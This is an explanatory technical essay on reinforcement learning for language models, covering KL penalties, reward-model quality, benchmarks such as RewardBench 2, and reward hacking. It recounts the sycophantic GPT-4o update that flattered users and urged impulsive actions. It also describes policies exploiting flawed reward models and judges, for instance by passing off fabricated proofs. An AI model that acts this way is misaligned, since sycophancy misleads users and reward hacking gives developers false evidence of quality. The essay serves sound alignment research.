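Lambert argues that restraining the optimizer is now mainly a way to keep training stable. When agents use tools over many turns, the policy in training can drift from the version that generated its samples, and the two can also compute slightly different probabilities because they run on different software. *GLM-5* therefore ignores any token whose probability differs by more than a factor of two between the training and sampling software. In TMax, a recipe for training agents to use a computer terminal, instability grew beyond 10 turns and was absent below five. A small KL penalty made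 training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe omits it.

According to Lambert, the KL penalty also matters less with checkable rewards because they are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. A rule that compares an answer with the known solution has no learned errors to exploit. Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping the penalty is riskier when a reward model or a language-model judge supplies the reward.

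DeepSeek-R1's developers avoided using a learned model to score individual reasoning steps. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), they did so because rewards for final answers were informative enough and a model that scores each step gives the policy another target to exploit.

Open-ended tasks still need learned rewards. Z.ai trained GLM-4.5 to follow instructions using a combination of fixed rules, a trained reward model and a model that writes critiques. Performance on a separate benchmark rose along with the reward, and the developers saw no clear evidence of reward hacking up to about 1,000 steps. They credit the combination for this, but the published curve includes no comparison with training on a single source of reward.

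For GLM-5's general training, the developers again combined three kinds of reward:

| Reward | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Precise | Cover only what a rule can express |
| Reward model that outputs a score | Consistent and efficient | Easier to exploit |
| Language model that evaluates the response | Harder to exploit | Scores vary more |

They also used expert human responses as examples, because training only on model-written text tends to make answers wordy and formulaic. In describing this stage, they don't give the weights of the three rewards or say whether training included a KL penalty.

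A KL term returns in GLM-5's final stage, which restores skills lost in earlier training. Checkpoints from earlier stages serve as teachers, and each token's training signal is log(π_teacher/π). The average of this signal over the policy's own samples is the negative KL divergence of the policy from the teacher. The teachers were trained with supervised or reinforcement learning, so any exploit they learned can pass to the final model.

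Repeated retraining of the reward model has a longer history in production, including at Anthropic and in Meta's work on Llama 2. Moonshot used a related method for Kimi K2, updating the model that judges open-ended answers throughout reinforcement learning with results from tasks that have checkable answers. Those tasks can help the judge model recognize correct reasoning, but they provide little evidence about whether advice is tactful or a story is good.

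### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, but it did not isolate the effect of each change.

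A small change in weights can reverse what training encourages. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point below an honest one on the primary signal and 2 points above it on user ratings. The flattering answer's total reward is 0.4 points lower with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, but 0.2 points higher with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. At β = 0.1, KL-penalized training would multiply the odds of the flattering answer over the honest one by 0.02 in the first case and by 7.4 in the second.

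Several checks failed to stop the release:

- Standard evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The metrics for such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to the reward.
- Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the user data were positive.

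OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try updates early. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

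The case shows that a reward can fail in a deployed system, but it does not show that the policy had passed a peak in true quality. OpenAI's account includes no reward curves or KL divergences, and the new mix of rewards may have favoured sycophancy from the first step of training. Predicting user ratings more accurately would not have solved the problem, because the ratings themselves favoured agreeable answers. An ensemble trained on those ratings would have favoured them too.

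### How well benchmarks predict results

Developers who want a better reward model need a way to recognize one before running a full training job. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, relevance and questions with several correct answers. In most categories, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, which makes it less likely that models have trained on them.

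The benchmark predicts best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses that Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, generated for each prompt. The correlation between benchmark score and average performance on seven other tests was 0.87. But choosing the best of 16 moves the policy by only about 1.8 nats, so the result is little evidence of how a reward model withstands strong optimization.

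PPO results were much less predictable. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting model against 17 reward models, using a KL coefficient of 0.05. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Very weak reward models gave worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all gave policies about as good as the DPO version.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. These reward models started from a different model than the policy, such as Llama Instruct instead of Tulu. Performance also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Lowering the KL coefficient to 0.0325 did not close the gap for reward models with a different starting point. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy a good reward model's training recipe instead of using the model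 itself.

Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so a reward model that led to a collapse soon after the peak could get the same score as one that did not. The similar results for most reward models therefore don't mean that they were equally robust.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) describes an earlier benchmark whose scores had a correlation of 0.77 with human preferences for the trained policies. Its results also suggest that a reward model's worst performance may be more informative than its average. This fits overoptimization, in which a policy can concentrate on the few areas where the reward model is weakest.

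### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that small gaps between a reward model's scores can make training very slow, even when every ranking is correct. Accuracy doesn't capture this problem because it doesn't depend on the size of the gaps.

Suppose a policy gives three responses equally often, and their true rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. One reward model scores them 0, 0.01 and 0.02, so it ranks every pair correctly. A second scores them 0.1, 0 and 1, so it ranks one of the three pairs wrong. If each response has its own adjustable weight, the true reward at first rises 45 times as fast when the policy is trained on the second model, because that model scores the best response much higher than the others.

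Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the reward variance, the variance of the scores among the policy's own responses to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time 10 times as long. The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so one policy can improve quickly and another slowly with the same reward model.

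They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, using a larger reward model as the true reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback. They also compressed the gaps in the true reward without changing its rankings. The table shows some of the rewards they compared, converted to a common scale.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
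|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy trained on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of passes over the data, training on one proxy worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward's advantage returned, because the proxies' gains levelled off sooner and could reverse. Policies trained on more accurate rewards also usually needed less KL divergence to reach a given true reward.

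After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.40 with average accuracy on the two kinds of response. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models, and Razin and colleagues note that the negative correlation is partly due to the compressed reward, which they built to be accurate but slow.

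A reward model with high variance still needs to be accurate. Among four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match. Proxies that were accurate on UltraFeedback but not on the policy's own responses also tended to cause reward hacking, which is evidence for training reward models on fresh samples from the policy.

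The optimizer can compensate for some of the slowness. Because GRPO normalizes the rewards in each group, shrinking all the gaps between rewards for a prompt by the same factor would not change its updates, apart from any KL penalty. But normalization also amplifies gaps that are mostly noise. Best-of-n depends only on how the rewards rank the responses, not on the size of the gaps, which may be one reason benchmark accuracy predicts its results better than it predicts PPO's.

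### Which lever matters more

One reason to improve the reward model is that restraining the optimizer only helps so much. In the earlier example, where the reward model's scores vary more for wrong answers than for correct ones, even the best KL penalty gives only 67% correct answers. The table shows the effect of a better reward model that reduces the standard deviation of wrong answers' scores from 1.3 to as little as 1, the same as for correct answers. Ranking accuracy is the chance that the reward model scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

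| Standard deviation for wrong answers | Ranking accuracy | Best β | Correct answers at best β | Correct answers at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 73% | 0.69 | 67% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 74% | 0.44 | 76% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 75% | 0.21 | 92% | 38% |
| 1.0 | 76% | As small as possible | 100% | 100% |

Reducing the standard deviation from 1.3 to 1.1 raises the best possible result by 25 percentage points, which no penalty could achieve with the original reward model. But ranking accuracy rises by only 2 points, so the improvement could easily fail to show up on a benchmark. The optimizer still needs to be restrained even with the better reward model, because a penalty of β = 0.1 is too weak and leaves the policy worse than it started.

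Developers can improve reward models by making them larger or giving them better data. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true reward declined later and less when the reward model was larger. Malik and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter reward model that scored 76.1 on RewardBench 2, while a related 8-billion-parameter model scored 72.8. For every starting model, training on two preference datasets together produced a higher score than training on either alone. Training can matter more than size. The highest-scoring model, at 84.1, had 8 billion parameters and outscored several with about 70 billion.

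The argument for restraining the optimizer is that no finite dataset covers every response a policy might find. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward as a compression of what people want, in which very different responses can get the same score. A sound proof and a fabricated one might both earn full marks, and optimization then favours whichever is easier to produce. More data can help the reward model score some of these responses differently, but a stronger policy can search for others. On this view, even checkable rewards leave gaps, because a rule that checks only the final answer gives the same reward however the policy reached it.

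A much larger judge does not necessarily close the gaps. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter policy learned to predict how a simulated household would respond to its actions. A 235-billion-parameter judge gave high scores to predictions that showed no real understanding of the environment. Bukharin and colleagues likewise found successful attacks on a 340-billion-parameter reward model.

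Optimizing against a learned judge can still produce real gains. *How2Everything* (2026) trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters for 1,000 steps to write better how-to instructions. The training judge scored them 10 to 13 points higher after training. GPT-5 measured gains 69% to 105% as large, but the training judge had learned from GPT-5's judgments. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more independent judge, measured gains 64% to 80% as large. Most of the improvement therefore carried over to other judges, although the judges may share some preferences.

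Restraining the optimizer slows useful changes as well as harmful ones, and the right strength is hard to set without measuring true quality. But restraint can limit the damage from errors nobody has identified, including errors in the labels. A penalty that kept GPT-4o close to its previous version could have reduced the shift towards sycophancy, whereas a reward model that predicted user ratings more accurately might have increased it.

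The reward model therefore determines how good a policy can become before further optimization makes it worse, and restraint determines whether training stops near that point. Developers can often relax restraint on tasks with reliable checks, because the reward has fewer errors to exploit, but on open-ended tasks they need both a good reward model and restraint.

Measuring true quality helps with both improving the reward model and restraining the optimizer, and it can be a better use of human labels than adding them to the training data. Suppose a developer has 300,000 comparisons and can afford 2,500 more. Under the law that Aouad and colleagues fitted, adding them to the reward model's training data would raise √(log M) by only 0.03%. The same 2,500 comparisons could distinguish a policy that wins 52% of the time from one that wins 50%, which could help the developer choose a checkpoint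 or a penalty strength. If the comparisons are between the latest policy's responses, the developer can also use them afterward to retrain the reward model, where they help more than the law predicts because they cover responses missing from the old data.
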